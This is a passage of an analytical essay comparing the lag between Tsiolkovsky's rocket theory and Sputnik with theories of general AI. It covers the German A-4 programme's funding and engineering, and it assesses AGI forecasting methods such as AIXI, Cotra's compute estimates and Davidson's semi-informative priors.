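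People who argued that spaceflight was impossible usually considered only one fuel or one way of using it. Esnault-Pelterie concluded in 1912 that reaching the Moon required atomic energy because he assumed a very low thrust. Bickerton thought the explosive had to lift itself, and Woolley assumed a slow exhaust. Winter writes that other scientists also thought only atomic energy would work, and some did not expect spaceflight until another century.

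In October 1939 a British popular magazine came closer to the truth. Practical Mechanics' *Beyond the Gravity Field* (1939) predicted that spaceships would probably run on liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, unless "some genius" learned to release atomic energy in larger quantities. The upper stages of the rocket that took Apollo to the Moon burned oxygen and hydrogen.

### Which forecasts survive

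These forecasts are a selected sample, so counting the hits and misses would not show how well people of the time predicted spaceflight. Historians have looked hardest at the papers of people who became famous. Writers also collect confident denials of spaceflight because they now look foolish, and have less reason to collect correct denials of inventions that never worked.

Copying errors can make the sample less reliable. Darling, in *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)*, quotes Woolley as calling the procedure "essentially impracticable", but the printed word is "unpractical". More seriously, Darling explains in brackets that the procedure was "shooting rockets into space", when Woolley was writing about carrying people to other planets. In the same review, Woolley proposed sending a rocket to a height of 100 miles.

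Many people left no forecast. Winter says most scientists were ashamed to speculate about space travel because it might damage their reputations. Their private opinions could have been more accurate than the published ones, or less, and there is now little chance of finding out.

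## How long the lag lasted and what closed it

The lag between theory and spaceflight lasted 54 years, from Tsiolkovsky's paper to Sputnik. It could also be measured from a different starting point, or only to 3 October 1942, when the German army's A-4 missile (later called the V-2) first flew successfully.

| Start | Year | Years to the A-4 (1942) | Years to Sputnik (1957) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's book on rocket motion | 1813 | 129 | 144 |
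| Tsiolkovsky's paper | 1903 | 39 | 54 |
| Oberth's book | 1923 | 19 | 34 |
| Goddard's flight at Auburn | 1926 | 16 | 31 |
| German army's liquid-fuel programme | 1932 | 10 | 25 |

Moore's book is the weakest starting point for measuring the lag. It contained the rocket equation, but it was about weapons. The pioneers of spaceflight do not seem to have read it, so the 144 years counted from it show only how long a piece of mathematics can go unread.

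The lag between a correct theory of spaceflight and spaceflight itself starts with Tsiolkovsky's paper. Oberth's book is a better starting point for measuring how long engineers needed, because hardly any engineer knew of Tsiolkovsky's paper for twenty years, while some of Oberth's readers began building engines within a few years. Goddard kept the Auburn flight of 1926 private until 1936, so counting from that flight measures little beyond his own work. Counting from 1932 shows how long the job took once a government was paying for it.

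The length of the lag also depends on which event is taken as its end. Petersen (2005) reports in *Engineering Consent* that the A-4 of October 1942 reached nearly 3,500 miles per hour (1.6 kilometres per second) and landed some 125 miles away, and he counts it as the first object humans sent into space. It climbed to about 85 kilometres, short of the 100 kilometres that most people now treat as the edge of space. It also reached only a fifth of orbital speed, and so had a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy per kilogram needed for orbit. The large liquid-fuelled rocket therefore arrived in 1942, but spaceflight as Tsiolkovsky meant it did not arrive until 1957.

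### The German army's programme

*The German V-2* (Dornberger 1963) dates the army's interest to the autumn of 1929, when Colonel Karl Becker's department began to study rockets and found "more fiction than fact". Dornberger ran the programme, so he had reason to stress how little he owed to others. But the army took up the subject because of the spaceflight craze. According to the University of Houston essay, an officer started the study after reading Oberth's book.

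The work nearly ended in 1931. A branch chief reported that a liquid-fuelled rocket could never lift itself, because the army's test engine produced 60 pounds of thrust and weighed 400 pounds with its tanks. Becker carried on, and in the autumn of 1932 the army built its first stand for liquid-fuelled engines at Kummersdorf. Just before Christmas the crew tried to light an engine with a torch on a long stick. The explosion wrecked the stand, and repairs took three months.

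Dornberger says the army wanted a powerful new weapon that the Treaty of Versailles did not forbid. This explanation is common, but the historian Michael Neufeld published an article about it in 2000 with the phrase "a popular myth reexamined" in its title, as listed in the IsisCB bibliography. The treaty may have helped to start the programme, but it cannot explain the programme's growth, because the large sums came a year after Hitler repudiated the treaty's military clauses in March 1935.

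Artillery better explains what the army built. Becker had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells at Paris from 125 kilometres away in 1918 (Neufeld, *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*). In March 1936 Dornberger, also an artilleryman, asked for a large rocket that would carry a hundred times the explosive of a Paris Gun shell twice as far and still fit through Europe's railway tunnels. This required 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of thrust for 65 seconds, while the army's biggest engine produced 3,300 pounds.

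Four men started the work at Kummersdorf: Dornberger, Wernher von Braun, a technician and a foreman. By 1937 about eighty people worked there, according to daviddarling.info. That May, about 300 moved to a new centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, which employed almost 17,000 by 1943.

The results compare with the best of the smaller groups as follows:

| Rocket | Year | Thrust (kg) | Exhaust velocity (km/s) | Height (km) |
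|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRD's 09 | 1933 | 25–33 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Goddard's best flight | 1937 | 131 or more | over 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RNII's Aviavnito | 1937 | 300 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| A-4 | 1942 | 25,000 | about 2.0 | 85 |

The A-4 outperformed small rockets because propellant made up more of its weight. Its exhaust was no faster than that of the best small engines. The 09 weighed 19 kilograms at launch and 14.5 when its propellant was gone, a mass ratio of 1.3, which gave it a delta-v of about 0.43 kilometres per second. The A-4 weighed about 13 tonnes full and a little over 4 empty, including its one-tonne warhead, which gave it a mass ratio of about 3 and a delta-v of 2.2 kilometres per second, five times the 09's.

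The A-4's exhaust velocity would have raised the 09's delta-v only to 0.54 km/s, while the A-4's mass ratio would have raised it to 1.8 km/s. The A-4 achieved that ratio with turbine-driven pumps, which allowed thin tanks, and a hull with little spare metal. Both took specialists years of paid work. The A-4's size also helped, because air slows a heavy rocket less than a light one.

### What each group spent

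The table's dollar figures use the official exchange rates, about 4.2 marks to the dollar in 1930 and 2.5 from 1934. The later rate overvalued the mark, so the army's true dollar figures were probably lower.

| Group | Money | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| British Interplanetary Society, research fund | £5 | about 25 |
| American Rocket Society, first rocket and stand | $49.40 | 49 |
| VfR, army grant of 1930 | 5,000 marks | 1,200 |
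| Caltech group, grant after its December 1938 report | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Goddard, Guggenheim grants, 1930–41 | $183,500 | 183,500, or under 20,000 a year |
| German army at Kummersdorf, yearly research budget | up to 80,000 marks | up to 32,000 |
| German army and air force, promised in 1936 | 11 million marks | 4.4 million |
| German army at Peenemünde, total | 300 million marks | 120 million |

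The Kummersdorf figure is too low to be the whole cost. Petersen reports a staff of 78 and salaries of 2,400 to 8,000 marks a year for civilian engineers. Even at the lowest salary, 78 people would cost 187,000 marks a year, more than twice the budget. The army must have paid wages from another account, and the real cost was probably over $100,000 a year once the staff reached that size. That is about five times Goddard's income, not counting the use of an army proving ground.

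The Peenemünde total overstates the cost of developing the rocket, because it also covers construction and running costs at a lavish site. Dornberger started a factory there before any A-4 had flown. In 1939 its planner estimated that the factory and a new town for its workers would cost 180 million marks. The armaments minister, Fritz Todt, complained in 1941 that the army had "created a paradise".

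The pioneers had no idea how much money the job needed. In 1941 Oberth, who did not know about the A-4, proposed a single-stage rocket with a range of 200 miles and asked for $10,000 to develop it. The army was spending about twelve thousand times that on a rocket of similar range, and the gap is still very large if we assume that much of the army's money was wasted. Goddard and the societies were right to blame their slow progress on a lack of money, but the sums they asked for would not have solved the problem.

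### Missing theory

Gaps in theory did little to delay spaceflight after 1923. In the foreword to Winter's history of the rocket societies, Frederick Durant recalls the British rocket engineer A. V. Cleaver's remark that 90 per cent of the science needed to reach the Moon was known by 1900, but the engineering was not. The percentage is a figure of speech, but the main results of the theory, from the rocket equation to Hohmann's ellipse, use physics older than Tsiolkovsky.

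The missing part of the science was substantial. Dornberger says that in 1936 experts took it as proven that a body steered by the air could not fly stably faster than sound, and the A-4 had to reach four and a half times that speed. His team had to settle the question by experiment. They also had no instrument that could measure the rocket's acceleration and calculate its speed from it, which they needed to cut the engine at the right moment. No theorist of spaceflight had answered such questions, and the army's engineers met them only when they tried to build a large rocket.

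Slow publicity is a more likely cause of the lag than slow discovery, since Tsiolkovsky's paper went almost unread for two decades. But a Berlin engineer who had read it in 1903 could not have done much with it, because the necessary materials were not yet available.

### Missing materials and industry

Dornberger argues that the time was not ripe until the early 1920s, when cheap light metals, manageable oxidizers and reliable electronics became available. This argument suits him because it makes the army's start look well timed, but others agree about the metals. Durant, for example, credits the aircraft industry of the 1920s with great advances in alloys and light structures. Duralumin and factory-made liquid oxygen were also recent products.

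This is the strongest argument against the idea that a government could have had the A-4 by 1920 if it had paid for it. Goddard's repeating rocket, for example, failed despite army backing in 1918, and Nikolai Tikhomirov's Soviet army laboratory, founded in 1921, did not fly a rocket until 1928, even though it used powder, the easier technology. Progress with state money was slow in the 1920s, at least with the small amounts these two men received.

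This reply is weaker for the years after about 1925. Goddard, the Berlin society and the Moscow volunteers could all obtain light alloys and liquid oxygen, as the German army could, but none of them built a rocket close to the A-4. A shortage of materials therefore cannot explain the difference. The army also lacked the control instruments it needed when it began the A-4, and paid people to invent them.

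Germany's industry and universities still mattered. When war broke out in 1939, Dornberger gave them about a hundred specific problems to solve, and he credits their work with large advances. A programme in 1905 would have had far fewer laboratories to turn to. I guess that a state effort could have succeeded in the early 1930s at the earliest, about ten years before the real one did.

### Missing money and purpose

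One comparison that comes close to an experiment is between Goddard and the German army, who worked on liquid-fuelled rockets at the same time. The army was ahead by 1934. Money is only part of the reason, because the army's large sums came later. By March 1936 it had an engine with more than three times the thrust Goddard reached in 1941, built on perhaps five times his income. It also had a salaried team with a range of skills, while Goddard had a handful of helpers and let almost nobody see his work.

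Von Braun's work offers a second comparison, because he worked for both the VfR and the army. In June 1932 the VfR's rocket, with a thrust of about 60 kilograms, went off course in front of the officers. In December 1934 his A-2, with a thrust of about 270 kilograms, rose a mile and a half by Dornberger's account, though other sources give 2.3 miles. The same man led the work, so talent alone cannot explain the change, but he also had two more years of experience.

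The Soviet institute shows that state money was not enough without a settled aim. It spread its effort over several kinds of rocket, and its liquid-fuelled engines were already far weaker than the German army's before the arrests could have had much effect.

In Germany, the rocket had a military purpose before it had large-scale funding. Becker told Dornberger in January 1936 that he would get more money only if he could show that the rocket had military value, and Dornberger wrote his requirements for the A-4 two months later. Fear of foreign rivals also helped the army get funding. That January, the German military attaché in Washington sent home a report on Goddard's rockets, and Petersen describes how the army used such news to argue for a bigger programme. Neufeld judges that Goddard had no technical influence on the Germans, so his main effect on the A-4 may have been to make its budget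 easier to defend.

More money could speed up the work only to a point. In September 1939 the army's commander-in-chief ordered that the missile be ready for use by September 1941 instead of 1943. The army first used it in combat in September 1944. Dornberger blamed Hitler for withholding support, and in November 1939 Hitler did cut Peenemünde's steel from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month. Neufeld finds that such cuts delayed development by only a few months and mainly slowed the factory, which was premature. He attributes most of the delay to the difficulty of the engineering.

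The army's purpose was also mistaken. Neufeld notes that historians have repeatedly shown that the missile had minimal strategic importance. It was mass-produced in an underground factory that used concentration-camp prisoners, and Petersen estimates that as many as 20,000 of them may have died in that camp complex. A government that had soberly weighed the costs and benefits would probably not have built the A-4 in the 1930s. Neufeld links the program's rapid expansion to Nazi rearmament, which went ahead regardless of cost or careful strategy. The army closed the gap early because its sponsors misjudged the missile's military value.

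The 39 years from Tsiolkovsky's paper to the A-4 therefore divide roughly into three periods. For the first twenty years, to 1923, few people knew the theory and industry was only beginning to supply what a rocket needed. For the next nine, to 1932, theory and materials were both available, and the main things missing were money and purpose. The last ten years were spent on funded engineering. On this rough division, a richer sponsor could have shortened the lag by about a decade.

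### From the A-4 to orbit

The A-4 had less than a quarter of the delta-v needed for orbit, and engineers spent the remaining 15 years of the lag on bigger engines, staging and better guidance. An unsigned essay on the history website Weapons and Warfare argues that the missile came too early because its builders lacked both the warhead and the electronics to make it effective.

The warhead was so important because the rockets were inaccurate. Dornberger reports that 74 per cent of the A-4s fired came down within a target circle of 18 miles, so most would miss anything smaller than a city. A nuclear warhead does far more damage at a distance than a tonne of ordinary explosive, which made a large, inaccurate and very expensive rocket worth buying. The Weapons and Warfare essay says the space race would have been impossible without government spending on nuclear missiles.

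The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik was such a missile. Less than four months later, the United States launched its own first satellite on a rocket that von Braun's team had developed from the A-4. The two rival governments had the same military purpose, and both had started from captured German missiles.

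## What the lag suggests about theories of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Mathematicians and computer scientists have published theories of it since 1950, before anyone could build it, much as Tsiolkovsky published his theory of spaceflight. The comparison suggests an argument:

1. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published a correct theory of how to reach orbit.
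2. The job also needed materials, engineering, money and a purpose, and nobody could tell from the theory when these would come.
3. Fifty-four years passed before a rocket put a satellite into orbit.
4. The early theories of AGI resemble Tsiolkovsky's, because they describe the goal without supplying the means.
5. So an early theory of AGI, even a correct one, is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

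This argument is an inference from the history of rocketry and does not come from a published source. Premises 1 to 3 rest on that history, but premise 4 is doubtful.

### Turing, Solomonoff and Hutter

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by typed conversation, with an interrogator questioning a person and a machine and trying to tell which is which. Most of the rocket pioneers avoided dates, but Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of a billion binary digits would do well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

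A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had that much memory by about 2000, as Turing predicted, but no program of that period could do what he expected. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a human character, as the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests, and Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, in 56 per cent. At 16 binary digits each, those numbers fill about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. His date was about 25 years too early, and a five-minute conversation covers only a small part of what AGI would have to do.

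Ray Solomonoff, an American who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI, published a theory of prediction in 1964. Suppose someone sees the digits 0101010101 and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method takes every computer program whose output begins with those digits and gives it a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so a program 10 binary digits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The probability of each possible next digit is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs printing that digit next. "Repeat 01 forever" is short, so it has more weight than longer programs that print the same digits and then something else.

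The method learns quickly in theory. Solomonoff later proved that if some program generates the data, the expected sum of the squared prediction errors, even over an endless sequence, is at most about 0.35 times that program's length in bits. But no computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them.

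Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, extended the theory from prediction to action in 2000. He called his ideal agent AIXI. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and then it chooses an action as follows:

- It finds every program that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far in response to its actions.
- It weights these programs by length, as Solomonoff did.
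- It calculates the weighted average of the total future reward for every possible plan.
- It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with the new observation.

AIXI needs no knowledge of any particular task, so it looks like a theory of general intelligence. Nobody can build it exactly, because it uses Solomonoff's method, which is incomputable.

AIXI is also less certain to be correct than Tsiolkovsky's theory was. An engineer could check the rocket equation on a test stand. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI can behave very badly if its designer chooses an unlucky programming language for measuring program length.

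The rocket's history does not show that AGI must be decades away. Adding its 54-year lag to the date of each theory would put AGI in 2004 based on Turing's paper, 2018 based on Solomonoff's and 2054 based on Hutter's. Two of these dates have passed, and there is no good reason to prefer the third.

### Whether any theory gives a required quantity

Engineers could use the rocket equation to calculate the mass ratio needed to reach orbit, then compare it with that of the rockets of their day to see how much improvement was needed.

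AIXI gives no such figure, because no finite amount of computing is enough. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Each extra binary digit of program length doubles the computation this version needs. A program of 100 binary digits is only as long as a dozen letters of text, but there are about 10³⁰ such programs. A machine that tested a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man.

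Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to giving a required quantity for general AI. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he used his knowledge of robot vision to estimate that the work of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

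He was right about the hardware. Supercomputers passed 100 trillion calculations a second in 2005, and a single modern AI chip can exceed that at the low precision AI programs use. But a fast enough computer does nothing without the right program, whereas a rocket with the right exhaust velocity and mass ratio has the delta-v to reach orbit if its builders can steer it.

Later researchers estimated the computing needed to train an AI system rather than to run one. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known of these studies in 2020. Her low estimate was the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations if it does 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. Her high estimate was the computing done by all the brains in human evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times the low figure. Her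 two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and a theory that left the mass ratio for orbit that uncertain would have been no use to a rocket designer.

The scaling laws for trained networks look more like the rocket equation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its builders use more computing. Ten times the computing lowers the error by about 11 per cent. Builders can use this to plan a larger model, as rocket engineers used the equation to plan a larger rocket. They could also calculate the speed a satellite needs from Newton's laws, but nobody knows what prediction error corresponds to AGI.

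### Davidson's estimate from past technologies

A forecaster who lacks a number the forecast needs can look at how long other inventions took. Davidson (2021) took this approach in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, also written at Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone isolated since 1956 should expect if they had heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived.

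He started from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, or has always happened. If each year is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, the rule puts the chance of success at one half in the first year and at 1 in n + 2 after n failures. Applied to AGI, it gives absurd results for the early years. By this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten.

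Davidson replaced the one half with a much smaller first-trial probability, 1/N. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. In the version he used most, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n) after n failures. If N is 100, the yearly chance falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 after a hundred failures.

He chose the range by looking at several reference classes, sets of past cases used to estimate a new one. The class he thought most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He said that he had listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. They appear in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*:

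| Achievement | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb, from before knowledge of the strong nuclear force | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| How DNA carries genetic information | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most classes of antibiotic | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| First aeroplanes to the Moon landing | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose computer to three billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
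| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Rapid reading and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Solar panels, to 2.6 per cent of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Steam engines, to 80 per cent of power in the United States | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

The supplement lists the two DNA achievements as one entry. Counting them separately reproduces the median of 75 years and the stated mean of 78.

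Spaceflight is already on the list as the endpoint of the entry for flight, so the rocket is not new evidence for this method. Adding Sputnik as a separate 54-year case would move the median only to 72.5 years. Many of the entries also measure something other than the time from theory to machine. The steam engine, for example, worked in 1712 and then took 148 years to spread.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, including the number of years between a technology's inception and its realization. They mentioned computers, from Charles Babbage's mechanical designs of the 1830s to Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. The lag between Tsiolkovsky and Sputnik belongs in this class. As the flight example shows, the length of such a lag depends heavily on what counts as inception. If the dream of flying is enough, the Moon landing also took thousands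 of years. The reviewers listed "flying to the moon" as an example in another suggested class, very hard ancient ambitions.

### The formula applied to the rocket

The yearly chances combine into a simple formula. The chance of failing in the first year is (N − 1)/N, in the second N/(N + 1), in the third (N + 1)/(N + 2), and so on. Multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, leaving (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n) as the chance of n failures in a row. The chance of success within n years is therefore

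n/(N − 1 + n).

The chance reaches 50 per cent after N − 1 years. The table applies this to the satellite and, for comparison, to the atom bomb, counted from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 to the first test in July 1945:

| First-trial probability | Even odds of a satellite, counting from 1903 | Satellite by 1957, counting from 1903 | Satellite by 1957, counting from 1923 | Bomb within 7 years of 1938 |
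|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1952 | 52% | 41% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 2002 | 35% | 26% | 7% |
| 1/300 | 2202 | 15% | 10% | 2% |

A forecaster in 1903 who used Davidson's best guess for AGI, 1/300, would have given spaceflight a 15 per cent chance by 1957. The forecast would not have been embarrassing, since events with a 15 per cent chance happen about one time in seven. A value of 1/50 would have made the forecast look excellent, but nobody in 1903 had a reason to choose it over 1/300.

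The rocket case does little to settle which value is right, because it favours each of the two higher values over the lowest by less than two to one. The probability of a first success in exactly the 54th year is 0.47 per cent with 1/50, 0.43 per cent with 1/100 and 0.24 per cent with 1/300. A forecaster who started out equally confident in all three should, after hearing about Sputnik, put 41 per cent on the first value, 38 per cent on the second and 21 per cent on the third.

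The formula gives AGI, after 70 years without success, an 8 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years at 1/50, 6 per cent at 1/100 and 3 per cent at 1/300.

Davidson also counted trials by effort instead of by time. One version counts each 1 per cent increase in the computing used for the largest AI system as a trial. A tenfold increase makes 231 trials, whether it takes a year or a decade, so rapid growth raises the chance of success. For AGI by 2036, his central figures were 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work and 15 per cent when he counted computing. He weighed these together, made some allowance for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18.

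### Objections to the method

The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. Davidson called his arguments for it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a generally clear explanation of the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for this probability as 4 per cent, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted years as trials. A first-trial probability of 4 per cent would have meant even odds of AGI within 24 years of Dartmouth.

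A commenter on a forum copy of that explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, rejected the idea, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. The objection is fair as a description of research. Nobody was trying to reach orbit in 1904, so it makes little sense to count that year as a failed attempt. Davidson accepted that the trials were not literally real, but used them to spread probability over the possible lengths of a project. He argued that other reasonable ways of spreading it would change his answer by less than a factor of two.

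The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits the history of rocketry badly. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the formula gives a 17 per cent chance of a satellite by 1923, when nobody had yet flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. By the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile able to launch a satellite, and the true chance for that year was very high. Davidson also tried models that require several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their yearly chances came within a factor of two of his simpler model's. That agreement is reassuring only if the forecaster does not know how many steps remain, and someone who had watched the missile tests in 1957 would have known that few remained.

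The method deliberately leaves out such knowledge. Davidson listed this as one of its weaknesses, since for some people the evidence about how close AGI is matters most. In 2021 he thought that including this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it is much less clear that including it would lower the estimate.

His list of technologies also contains only successes. He divided his conservative estimate of the first-trial probability by three to allow for this, but he chose that factor by judgement. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), which reviews a draft, begins with a general complaint about mathematical papers whose key assumptions are scattered through the text. The most important assumptions in his report are at least easy to find, and readers can put in their own numbers.

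### Where the analogy fails

Rocket builders used rocket theory. Oberth's readers had his equations before they had engines, and the A-4 had the high mass ratio that the rocket equation requires. AI did not develop this way. The systems that made AI useful are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that a training program tunes on examples. Their builders improved them mainly by making them larger and giving them more data and computing, not by working out approximations of AIXI that need less computing. Turing came closer to describing how these systems are made than the later theorists did. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write the program for his test by hand, and suggested that it might be quicker to build a simple "child machine" and teach it.

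If builders do not need the theory, its date is irrelevant, and premise 4 fails. Aviation is a precedent. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the year of Tsiolkovsky's paper, using tables of measurements from their own wind tunnel. Ludwig Prandtl did not publish a theory that could predict the lift of a real wing until the end of the First World War, so nobody could have used its publication to predict the aeroplane.

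Another difference is that AI already has sponsors. Tsiolkovsky's theory had none for decades, and the gap between theory and practice narrowed only when armies began to pay. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, from figures compiled by the *Financial Times*, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, this is more than two hundred times what the German army spent on the whole Peenemünde programme. Not all of it is for AI, and a data centre can serve many customers. Still, Davidson's central estimate assumed that spending on computing for the largest AI systems would reach only $1 billion by 2036, so the versions of his model that count computing would probably give higher chances of general AI today.

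Computing power has also become available, partly for unrelated reasons. Chip makers developed fast parallel processors for video games, and researchers then found they worked well for training neural networks, much as rocket builders found liquid oxygen in factories that used it for welding.

AI in 2026 therefore resembles rocketry after 1932 more than rocketry in 1903, but that does not mean general AI is imminent. The first successful A-4 flight came ten years after the German army began paying for liquid-fuelled rockets, and Sputnik came fifteen years after that. Much of those 25 years went on problems that no theorist had foreseen, such as flying stably faster than sound. AI builders may also meet problems that nobody has foreseen.

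### Short lags and unfinished ones

The rocket is only one case, and it is remembered because it succeeded. Nuclear weapons took far less time. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence of fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six years and seven months later, on 16 July 1945. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* counts 15 years for the bomb because it starts the count in 1930.

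An estimate of the quantity required can shorten the lag between theory and practice by attracting money, even when the estimate is wrong. Fission had such an estimate, which theories of AGI lack. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of the rare form of uranium. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, about 80 times as much. But their figure was small enough to persuade the British government that a bomb was possible during the war, and the Americans later spent about $2 billion on building one.

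A correct quantity does not guarantee a short lag either. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a gas has to be, and for how long, to yield useful energy from nuclear fusion. Governments have paid for fusion research ever since, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. Fusion power has no completion date, so it is missing from lists of finished technologies like the one above. A forecaster who had only such lists would think that serious, well-funded efforts always succeed eventually.

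The time from theory to machine was 54 years for rockets and under seven for the atomic bomb, and fusion has gone more than 70 years without a result. This range gives very little guidance for a new case. It supports the argument's modest conclusion that we can't predict from an early theory when its machine will be built, and it counts equally against using the rocket to show that AGI is far off.

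### What forecasters expect in 2026

Current forecasts of AGI come mostly from surveys, betting and forecasting websites, and models of growth in computing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the American research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found that forecasts from prediction markets and computing-based models centre on the 2030s, and that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years.

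The largest survey that Sarma and colleagues cite asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median answer for when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two answers ought to be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Sarma and colleagues note that even for a single definition, the framing can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

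More recent forecasts vary just as widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a forecast of October 2032 for its "first general AI system".

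These forecasts are better than those of the rocket age because they usually include dates and definitions, so they can be checked later. But as with Nebel's and Pendray's promises, some of the most confident come from people who are raising money to build the thing they predict. Builders also know things that outsiders do not, as Korolev did when he forecast the satellite race 17 days before Sputnik. Without a record of past AGI forecasts that have come due, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a builder's confidence comes from knowledge or from the need to raise money. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check its methods.

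They recommend that governments prepare for a range of dates and agree in advance on what evidence would change their plans, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. The rocket's history supports watching such measures. In 1934, an observer could have judged how near the large rocket was better from the thrust of the German army's A-2 and the altitude it reached than from Tsiolkovsky's writings, though the army kept those figures secret.
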